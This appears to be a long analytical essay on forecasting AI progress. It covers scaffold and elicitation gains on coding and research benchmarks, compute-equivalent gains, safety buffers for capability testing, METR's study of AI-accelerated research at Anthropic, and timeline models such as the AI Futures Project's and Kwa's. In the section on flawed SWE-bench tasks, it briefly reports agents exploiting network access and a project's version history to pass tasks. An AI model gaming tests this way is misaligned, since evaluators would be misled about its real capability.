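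The researchers left out inference scaling for a similar reason, since a curve fitted to older models can't show how scores respond when a model thinks for longer. They suggested that later work add a separate factor for it. Leaving it out was defensible for a method that relies on past data, but it excluded the gain that companies were then pursuing hardest.

### The scores at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores as of the end of 2025, which allows a fair comparison.

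| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast for January 2026 | High-elicitation forecast | Best score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

The high case was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench, where little elicitation had gone into the data. RE-Bench scores passed the expert level about a year before the best guess of December 2026, but within the 95% interval. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro because nobody had tested some other strong models. A survey of 421 people made similar errors, with median forecasts of 88% on SWE-bench Verified and 62% on Cybench, but its median forecast of 1.1 on RE-Bench was very close.

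The low case should be compared with a result from a simple scaffold. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a page that collects results, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 77.8% in February 2026 with mini-SWE-agent. According to the SWE-bench project, this agent has only a command line and a simple loop. It has fewer tools than Pimpale and colleagues gave their models, though the limits on length may differ. The score was still 24 percentage points above the low-case forecast.

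Opus 4.5 scores 78% with the simple scaffold and holds the table's record of 80.9% with a better setup, a gain of only about 3 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a better setup had added 29 points. Companies trained newer models for this kind of work, so these models probably do without prompting what elaborate scaffolds used to make older ones do, such as writing a test and trying again. There is also less room for improvement when the simple scaffold already gets 78%.

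Results on a harder coding benchmark are similar. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI's models in a plain command-line scaffold and in Codex, OpenAI's own coding software. Codex added 25 points for GPT-5 but only 4 for the newer GPT-5.4. It added 12 and 15 points for two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, so the stronger model seems to depend less on the software. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points higher in the plain scaffold than Anthropic had reported.

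But scaffolds still matter. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that a February 2026 upgrade to its scaffold, test environments and token limits raised scores significantly. GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model than any of these, lost more than a third of its score when a harness withheld its earlier reasoning. Forecasters shouldn't assume that the gap between simple and elaborate setups will stay fixed, because its size depends on whether the simple setup lacks something that the model can't supply for itself.

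The later dates support the same conclusion. In the high case, the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That forecast was very close, as insidejob.pages.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), another collection of results, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April. In the low case, the score would not reach 90% until January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% with mini-SWE-agent by September 2026, so models passed 90% at least 16 months earlier than the low case forecast. Developers seem to have built much of the elicitation into the models, whereas a forecast that leaves elicitation out assumes that only users will supply it.

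#### Flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Flaws in the benchmark make the 6-point error hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had tests that reject correct solutions. If a model could never pass those tests, the highest possible score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%.

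Epoch AI put the error rate at only 5 to 10% and doubted that flawed tasks had held scores near 80%. It found that 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. The later score of 97% also shows that models can somehow pass most of the flawed tests. They may have seen the problems and solutions in training, which was OpenAI's other complaint. Scaffolds with an unrestricted command line create another risk, and the Center for AI Safety describes agents exploiting network access and a project's version history.

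Flawed tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them. Nobody knows the net effect, so we can say only that the high case for SWE-bench was roughly right. The evidence that the low cases were too low is stronger. Leaked solutions might explain part of the 24-point error on SWE-bench, but RE-Bench scores also came out far above a forecast based on little elicitation.

### Expressing the gain as training compute

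A forecaster who wants to add better elicitation to a model of compute and algorithms needs a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p, and the same model scores p* with some enhancement. If an ordinary model would need compute C′ to reach p*, then

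compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer's developers trained a small language model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, which took about 0.1% of the compute used in its original training. On benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The estimated gain on those benchmarks was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold, or almost two years of growth if training compute grows fivefold a year.

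The conversion to training compute holds only for those tasks. A calculator doesn't improve a model's writing, while 20 times more training compute would improve most of its abilities. The comparison with GPT-3 is also rough because the two models differ in design and training data. Most of the enhancements in the survey had gains equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, but researchers may have chosen benchmarks on which their methods do well.

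Very large values can mean that extra training compute hardly helps on a test. In one case, the formula gave a gain of 1.2 million from better training data and majority voting, in which the model answers many times and submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high. For many agent tasks, the number is meaningless because a bare model that can't run code would fail no matter how much compute it was trained with.

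Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining several enhancements gives less than the product of their separate gains, and the Astra results are consistent with this. A forecaster should add a compute-equivalent gain only to a trend measured with a fixed, simple setup. A trend in the best public scores already includes past improvements in scaffolds, so adding the gain there would count it twice.

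### Safety margins for later elicitation

When a developer tests whether a model is dangerous, the result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody may find a better scaffold after release. Davidson and colleagues found that the extra training for such enhancements typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people can afford it than can afford to train a leading model.

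They recommend that developers test with the best enhancements available and add a safety buffer, so that protective measures start at a lower capability than the one that would be dangerous. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts and reached a threshold if it passed half of the tasks, so it could trigger the safeguards while failing most of the time.

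Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. This comparison offers some protection against later improvements in elicitation, because a better scaffold would probably help both models. But it would also make both more capable than they were when Anthropic tested them, so Anthropic would need to revisit its earlier judgement of Fable 5.

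Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank. In the Center for AI Safety's tests, GPT-5.4 mini scored about one point higher than the smaller GPT-5.4 nano in the simple scaffold and about one point lower in Codex. These differences may be due to chance, but the reversal is a reason not to conclude much from a close ranking.

The right size for a buffer is hard to know. Two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A developer who had used that figure as the buffer for Astra would have set it too low, because the Provider Adapter added 36 points at the max setting. A buffer large enough to cover every case in this section might restrict many harmless models.

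A safety forecast can reasonably include gains that a best guess leaves out, partly because the two forecasts are about different things. An economist may want to know what a typical user will get from a model. A model's danger depends on the best result that any capable group can get from it, so a safety forecast should assume that someone will put a lot of effort into drawing out the model's capabilities, even if the forecast isn't deliberately cautious.

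Forecasters need a further reason to include gains that nobody has achieved yet. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test of dangerous skills, a score of 60% counts as dangerous, and there is a 30% chance that someone will find a scaffold that adds 25 points within a year. The best guess is still 40%. But if being unprepared is five times as bad as preparing needlessly, a 30% chance is enough to justify preparing, so the safety forecast should include the gain.

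Davidson and colleagues point out that developers may need a smaller buffer for later improvements if they monitor how people use a model and can restrict it. This works when the model runs on the developer's own computers, but a developer that has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, can't withdraw them when a better scaffold appears.

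## AI systems speeding up AI research

People found the algorithms, training methods and scaffolds behind past progress, and AI systems now help them look for more. If that help speeds up research, better AI arrives sooner and speeds it up further. Forecasts that include this feedback loop differ widely because a small difference in its assumed strength determines whether progress keeps accelerating or settles back towards its old pace. Until late 2026, there was very little data on the feedback loop.

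### How the loop works and what slows it

The feedback loop starts when AI takes over some of a company's research tasks, so far mostly programming. Researchers can then test more ideas each month and find better algorithms sooner. Those algorithms raise the company's effective compute, so the next model can take over more tasks.

The tasks that AI can't do limit the speed-up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit:

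speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time spent on tasks AI helps with, and s is how many times faster AI makes those tasks. If AI does half the work instantly, p/s is zero and the speed-up is 1 / 0.5 = 2. A ten-month project then takes five months, because people still have to do the other half. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the speed-up is 10, and at 95% it is 20. Research speed-ups can therefore stay modest for a long time and then rise steeply as AI takes over the last tasks.

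The law assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they may write far more code once it takes less effort to write. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. In one such model, output is the square root of the product of code and other work, so eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 2.8 times the output.

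Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion. A useful check comes from the LessWrong discussion of Kwa's note. If half of a researcher's time went to other work, and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that work, code output could at most have doubled. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the other work limits code output less than this assumes or that much of the new code is worth less than the old.

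Experiments also need chips, which automated researchers don't supply. How much this matters depends on how well extra labour can make up for scarce compute. The table compares two common formulas that give labour and experimental compute equal weight, with compute held constant.

| Research labour | Output if labour substitutes fairly well: √(labour × compute) | Output if it substitutes poorly: 2 / (1/labour + 1/compute) |
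|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 1.98 |

The formulas nearly agree at today's level of AI assistance but differ fivefold once AI multiplies research labour by 100. Data from the early years therefore can't easily show which formula will hold later.

Ideas also get harder to find. In the rule for algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues used, β measures how quickly this happens and λ how much extra research effort helps. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of software efficiency A multiplies research effort by 2^φ, because the same chips can now run more and better AI researchers. The rule becomes

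dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β + λφ),

and each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λφ) times as long as the one before. If λφ is larger than β, the doublings get shorter, and software progress is superexponential without any new chips. If it is smaller, they get longer. With β at 1 and λφ at 1.2, the tenth doubling takes 0.29 times as long as the first. With λφ at 0.8, it takes 3.5 times as long.

Nobody has measured these exponents well enough to rule out either case. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham addressed the same question in July 2026 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which, according to METR's *Notes*, introduces a paper on whether feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

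### What the AI Futures Project corrected in December 2025

AI 2027 had to assume a speed-up for every level of capability between current AI and a superhuman coder, and it interpolated these on a logarithmic scale. If an AI is halfway to the superhuman coder in orders of magnitude of effective compute, the logarithm of its speed-up is also halfway between the values for current AI and the superhuman coder.

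This choice gives large speed-ups early. The table shows the result for an invented case in which the speed-up is 1.1 today and 5 with a superhuman coder. The last column shows the result of interpolating the speed-up minus 1, the part AI adds.

| Share of the way to a superhuman coder | Interpolating the speed-up | Interpolating the speed-up minus 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
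| 50% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 |

Both columns start and end at the same values, but in the first, AI more than doubles the pace of research by the halfway point. The AI Futures model of December 2025 used much lower intermediate speed-ups. About half of the difference comes from the programming error that titotal's critique helped expose, and the other half from the forecasters' more pessimistic view of how much AI helps before coding is fully automated.

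The old model also left out diminishing returns. It contained an unintended assumption that a permanent speed-up of 2 would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever. If β is 1 and algorithms were improving threefold a year, the growth rate doubles at first, but the faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and growth drifts back to its old rate. Software ends up twice as efficient as it would otherwise have been, which is a lead of less than eight months. Under the old assumption, the lead would have grown by a year every year.

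The third correction was to count the compute used for experiments, because a model that counts only labour implies that enough AI programmers could produce almost any amount of progress. The weaker effect of automation accounts for about two of the five years added to the forecast for the superhuman coder.

After the automated coder, the next milestone in the new model is the superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete. Besides coding skill, it needs research taste, which is the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The project can then make more progress with the same chips, which matters most when experiments are the bottleneck.

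The new model made a runaway loop less likely but did not rule it out. In AI 2027, once AI did all the research, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, with improvements in research taste alone, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. The doublings still got shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shrank at least as fast as in AI 2027. A forecaster who reported only the median case would have left out this possibility.

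### Coding uplift as an input

Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would rather extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers than extrapolate time horizons, if the speed-up had been measured every six months. By August 2026, he and his colleagues had enough figures to try. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. One uses revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers at leading AI companies work with AI.

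Time horizons suited this purpose poorly, because of the disputes over which horizon an automated coder needs and how fast the trend accelerates. The uplift of an automated coder is easier to estimate. The authors assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so in the simplest version of the method

months to the automated coder = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)),

where u is the present uplift, U is the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder, and D is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2, 20 and 5. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings or about 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

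The present uplift was the hardest of these to estimate. METR (2026) tried to measure it by having developers do some tasks with AI and some without. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The results therefore probably left out those who expected the most help. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to record. Kokotajlo treated the low end of METR's results, 1.04, as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, an average of 4, in an internal survey in April 2026.

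With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, the forecast date for the automated coder is spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4. The method therefore removes much of the dispute about the end of the trend, but it introduces a new dispute about where the trend is now.

The doubling time came mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. This estimate was lengthened to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model at the end of that period, was above Anthropic's long-run capability trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

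Lifland and colleagues argue that exaggeration by employees doesn't distort the trend unless it is increasing. This is right if people inflate the gain by a constant factor. If the true gain is always a third of the reported one, the real uplift rose from 1.08 to 2, and the gain doubled just as fast as reported. But staff who hear every week that AI is transforming their work might well exaggerate more over time.

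A separate survey suggests slower growth. METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, which implies that the gain above 1 doubled about every seven months. They expected a multiplier of only 2.5 by March 2027. The survey measured value rather than coding speed, and METR had reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

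The methods based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Their final median dates for the automated coder still differed by more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They also estimated that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario.

### METR's study of Anthropic

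These forecasts relied on surveys and public scores because most of the relevant data was inside the companies. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's researchers examined such data at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether something would soon limit it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's report at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

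METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and past gains in algorithmic efficiency. Its researchers also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

METR then wrote a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR published the shortened report on 5 November.

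Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. According to METR's summary, as translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, an acceleration this large would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would probably have had to grow remarkably.

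The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called that share very uncertain. It also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

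Anthropic's researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, and AI does little research entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

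METR had also changed its view of what to look for. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automated all of it. By August, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI, as Benzinga (2026) reported. METR also reviewed Anthropic's newer report and said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

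In its August statement, Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR's estimate compares overall progress with an earlier period when researchers already had some help from AI. Overall progress also includes growth in training compute, which AI assistance doesn't speed up. The two figures can therefore differ even when everyone agrees on the facts.

### From a twofold acceleration to a 2027 forecast

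Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts forward sharply. They read METR's estimates as implying that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. Attributing 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration to AI gives about the same number (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). With the same 80% share, METR's rounded figure of 2 gives 1.8, and the values of 1.3 and 3 that would not have surprised METR give 1.24 and 2.6. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the figure would be 1.45.

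To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, AI must multiply research labour by much more than 1.7, because it can speed up only some of the inputs to progress. Suppose half of past progress came from growing training compute, which continues at the same rate. Software progress must then run at 2.4 times its old rate to bring the total to 1.7. If research labour has two-thirds of the weight in producing software progress, as in one of Whitfill and colleagues' tests, and experimental compute has the rest, AI has to multiply labour by 3.7. Making researchers only 1.7 times as productive would speed up overall progress by about 21%.

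The same arithmetic casts doubt on the poll of Anthropic's staff. If AI really made every researcher 12 times as productive, overall progress would be about three times as fast, at the top of METR's range.

The estimate surprised the forecasters. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of at least 1.7x by November 2026. According to Lifland and colleagues, the estimate put actual progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, although in August they had judged progress slower than the scenario. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

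All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, if nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast was the end of 2028. The authors named METR's report as the biggest reason for the change and supported the new date with several calculations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend improvement in research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
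| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model, if software progress alone can sustain the loop | sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures model runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

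The calculation based on research taste matters most for choosing a base case, because it assumes that automation adds nothing beyond the present acceleration. A forecaster who doubts that the loop will get stronger could still arrive at 2027, provided the recent rate continues and the estimate of current research taste is about right.

The last method starts with the old model's simulations and discards every run that disagrees with the new evidence. Fewer than 40 runs in 1,000 would have an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The remaining runs depend on unusual combinations of parameters, so the result is sensitive to details of the model that hardly affected its main forecast. The method also assumes that one of those combinations is correct, although the surprise might mean the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no strong conclusion.

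When they also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because most of the runs they had kept showed even faster growth. In the typical run, AI also reached the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI mostly assisted and rarely made its own contributions.

The agreement among the other methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them rely on Anthropic's surveys, index scores or record of automation. An error in how the company measures its own progress would affect all of those methods. The latest date comes from the self-reported uplift, which the paper says may be too optimistic, but the paper also gives reasons to expect uplift to grow faster than exponentially.

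Assuming no deliberate slowdown could change the forecast date as much as any technical assumption. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 is 60% without a slowdown, and there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is then 42%, so the median falls after 2027. The same article also called for a pause, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down. A forecast meant to inform the decision about whether to slow down has to show what happens without a slowdown, but a company planning for 2028 needs the overall probability.

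### Redactions, rival causes and bottlenecks

Readers can't check METR's central judgement because of redactions. METR admits that these force the public to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers are very unsure how to combine the evidence. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his.

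His agreement adds little independent support because he was working from the same private data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them. Its staff also hadn't expected a large acceleration, so their expectations are less likely to have biased the finding.

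Unreleased models account for some of the measured acceleration. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. That figure covers acceleration from all causes, unlike the AI Futures Project's. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

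There are other explanations for a jump like that. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had earlier suggested that Anthropic might be catching up with its rivals, or might have raised training compute by an unusual amount for one generation of models. A third possibility was that AI was learning general skills for long tasks, which would speed up progress on benchmarks even if AI gave researchers no help. He doubted that AI-assisted research was the cause. METR's access to Anthropic's compute figures largely answers the suggestion about training compute. Anthropic may still have been catching up, and METR warns that the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later acceleration.

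Reasoning models are a less convincing explanation for the whole change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and includes the first year of these models, so the baseline already contains much of that gain. To account for the whole change, reasoning models would also have to explain a second acceleration after October 2025.

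Benchmark progress may also overstate progress in research. Anthropic's index favours tasks with answers that a computer can check, but no such test exists for choosing a good research direction. In another METR study, maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, according to METR's *Notes*. A constant gap between passing tests and producing acceptable work wouldn't make progress falsely appear to accelerate, but a gap that widened as companies trained harder on checkable tasks would. METR also saw evidence that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects, so it could also understate progress.

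The compute bottleneck is the strongest reason to doubt that the acceleration will continue. METR found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would be a significant limit over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in that finding. Lifland and colleagues' 2027 date falls mostly within those 12 months. METR's finding gives little support to a forecast for 2029 or 2030, especially if compute growth slows around 2028, as OpenAI's spending plans suggest it might.

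There are good reasons to include the acceleration METR measured in the base case for the next year, at about its present size and with a range at least as wide as METR's. A forecast that extends the trend since October 2025 already includes this acceleration, so multiplying by 1.7 would count it twice. Further acceleration belongs in a separate scenario with its own probability, because it depends on how well labour can replace scarce compute, and today's modest speed-ups provide little evidence about that.

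## Pessimistic and no-gain scenarios

If a forecaster puts further AI-driven acceleration in a separate scenario, readers will also want to know how AI might develop without it and how slow progress could be at worst. Forecasters often answer both questions with a single low scenario. But "low" can mean at least four different things, and the resulting projections can differ more from each other than from the base case.

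### Four kinds of low scenario

Suppose the best AI model has a time horizon of 12 hours, and horizons have been doubling twice a year, with growing compute and better algorithms each contributing one doubling. The forecaster's base case also includes AI-assisted research and a new training method, each of which adds half a doubling a year. The table shows this hypothetical base case and four low scenarios.

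| Assumption for the next two years | Doublings | Time horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Base case: the old trend plus both new gains | 6 | 768 hours |
| One named gain switched off: the new training method fails | 5 | 384 hours |
| The old trend continues without either new gain | 4 | 192 hours |
| An active obstacle: the old trend continues, but a chip shortage stops compute growth | 2 | 48 hours |
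| Capability stays at today's level | 0 | 12 hours |

Removing one capability gain from a forecast shows how much the forecast depends on it. Pimpale and colleagues' low-elicitation forecasts were roughly of this kind. The rest of the projection stays as optimistic as before, so the result is a poor worst-case scenario.

Continuing the old trend shows what would happen without any acceleration. A conclusion that holds at the trend's 192 hours doesn't depend on AI speeding up research, so it is useful in an argument with someone who doubts that speed-up. However, the old trend includes the effect of past discoveries, so a forecaster who assumes no new methods at all should expect slower growth.

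An obstacle such as the compute slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modelled removes something the old trend relied on. Modelling such an obstacle shows how vulnerable a forecast is to that failure, but not how likely the failure is.

A scenario that freezes AI capability at today's level shows how much could change through adoption alone, since companies would still be finding uses for existing models. For example, if a school's way of testing students already fails with today's AI, the school needs a new one whether or not the technology improves.

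A no-gain scenario is a lower bound only if nothing else gets worse. In the example, leaving out the new gains gives 192 hours, but a chip shortage reduces that to 48. If the shortage also slowed the search for better algorithms, the result would be even lower. The frozen scenario isn't a strict lower bound on what people can use either, because a company can withdraw a model or raise its price.

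### Kwa's model without the most disputed gains

Thomas Kwa tested how much of a fast forecast remains without several disputed gains. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note, he reduced the AI Futures model from 33 parameters to 8. He also stopped using time horizons as an input because he thought they were too poorly defined to determine how fast their growth accelerates.

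The first equation describes how quickly algorithms improve:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

S is the efficiency of the algorithms and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI does half of the tasks, each of the others gets twice as much human labour. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

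The second equation describes how better AI takes over more tasks:

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

C × S is effective compute, and E is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks. The logistic function σ keeps f between 0 and 1, and v sets how quickly automation responds to more effective compute. Together, the two equations produce the feedback loop between better AI and faster research.

Kwa based the parameters on other models and on asking around, and calls them educated guesses. He assumed that AI could do 25 to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that algorithms were improving fivefold a year. In his model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year and research staff double every year until 2029, after which both grow more slowly.

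The median date for 99% automation is late 2032, though the note also gives mid-2032 in one place. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high in most runs.

In a rough calculation with middle values for the present share of automation and for v, effective compute has to grow about 2 million-fold for automation to reach 99%. If compute and algorithms kept their starting growth rates, effective compute would grow 13-fold a year and complete that growth in 5.7 years, around September 2031. The model's median date is about a year later, partly because compute and staff grow more slowly after 2029.

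#### What Kwa excluded

Kwa made three assumptions that he describes as deliberately conservative, meaning they err towards lower capability. One is that time horizons don't grow superexponentially. Another is that AI never does all of the research, however capable it becomes. In the AI Futures model, by contrast, AI does all the coding once it is capable enough.

His third assumption was that tasks can't substitute for each other. If people are slow at choosing experiments, AI can't make up for it by writing more code. The speed-up in research labour is then 1 / (1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks automated. This is Amdahl's law with instant automation, and it gives a 100-fold speed-up when 99% of tasks are automated.

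The model also leaves out any separate effect of superhuman research taste, so it can't show how quickly AI would advance after automating research. Kwa notes that this progress could be faster than his model predicts.

Other choices make the forecast earlier. The AI Futures model treats labour and compute as slight complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Kwa instead used a Cobb-Douglas formula, like the square-root formula in the previous section, which lets labour replace compute more easily. He acknowledges that this makes the forecast earlier but argues the effect is small.

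The arithmetic mostly supports him. With compute fixed and labour weighted at 23.5%, the middle of his range, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by 2.95 with his formula and by 2.3 with the AI Futures Project's median degree of substitution.

Another assumption seems to favour an earlier date. Kwa assumes that once AI can do a task, it works much faster than people and never holds up the rest of the work. In the AI Futures model, AI is only somewhat faster at first. So "conservative" describes the three exclusions but not Kwa's model as a whole.

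#### What the result supports

Kwa's result is good evidence that a forecaster can predict very high automation by the early 2030s without assuming superexponential growth or complete automation. Objecting to those two assumptions is therefore not enough to reject the AI Futures forecasts. The evidence for the date itself is weaker, and Kwa doesn't put much weight on it.

The simpler model and the one it simplifies both assume that effective compute determines how much research AI can automate, and that this share follows an S-shaped curve. Kwa's parameters also come partly from other forecasts, so agreement between the models is not independent confirmation. He considers a backtest infeasible because AI automated very little research before 2025.

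The result depends more on chips than on automated labour. With middle values for the weights, going from 37.5% to 99% automation gives each remaining task about 62 times as much human labour but raises research output only 2.4-fold, while three years of compute growth at Kwa's rate raises it about 7-fold. Every run assumes the same compute growth, so none includes a severe chip shortage.

The rate of algorithmic progress also matters a lot. In the rough calculation, starting with threefold annual improvement instead of fivefold delays the date from September 2031 to early 2033.

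Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. He describes a wall as something like slower growth in compute and staff from about 2030, no breakthroughs in model design, and companies finding nothing new to spend resources on. That exception covers many of the outcomes a pessimist worries about. The model can't be used to estimate how likely those outcomes are, so its slowest runs shouldn't serve as a worst case.

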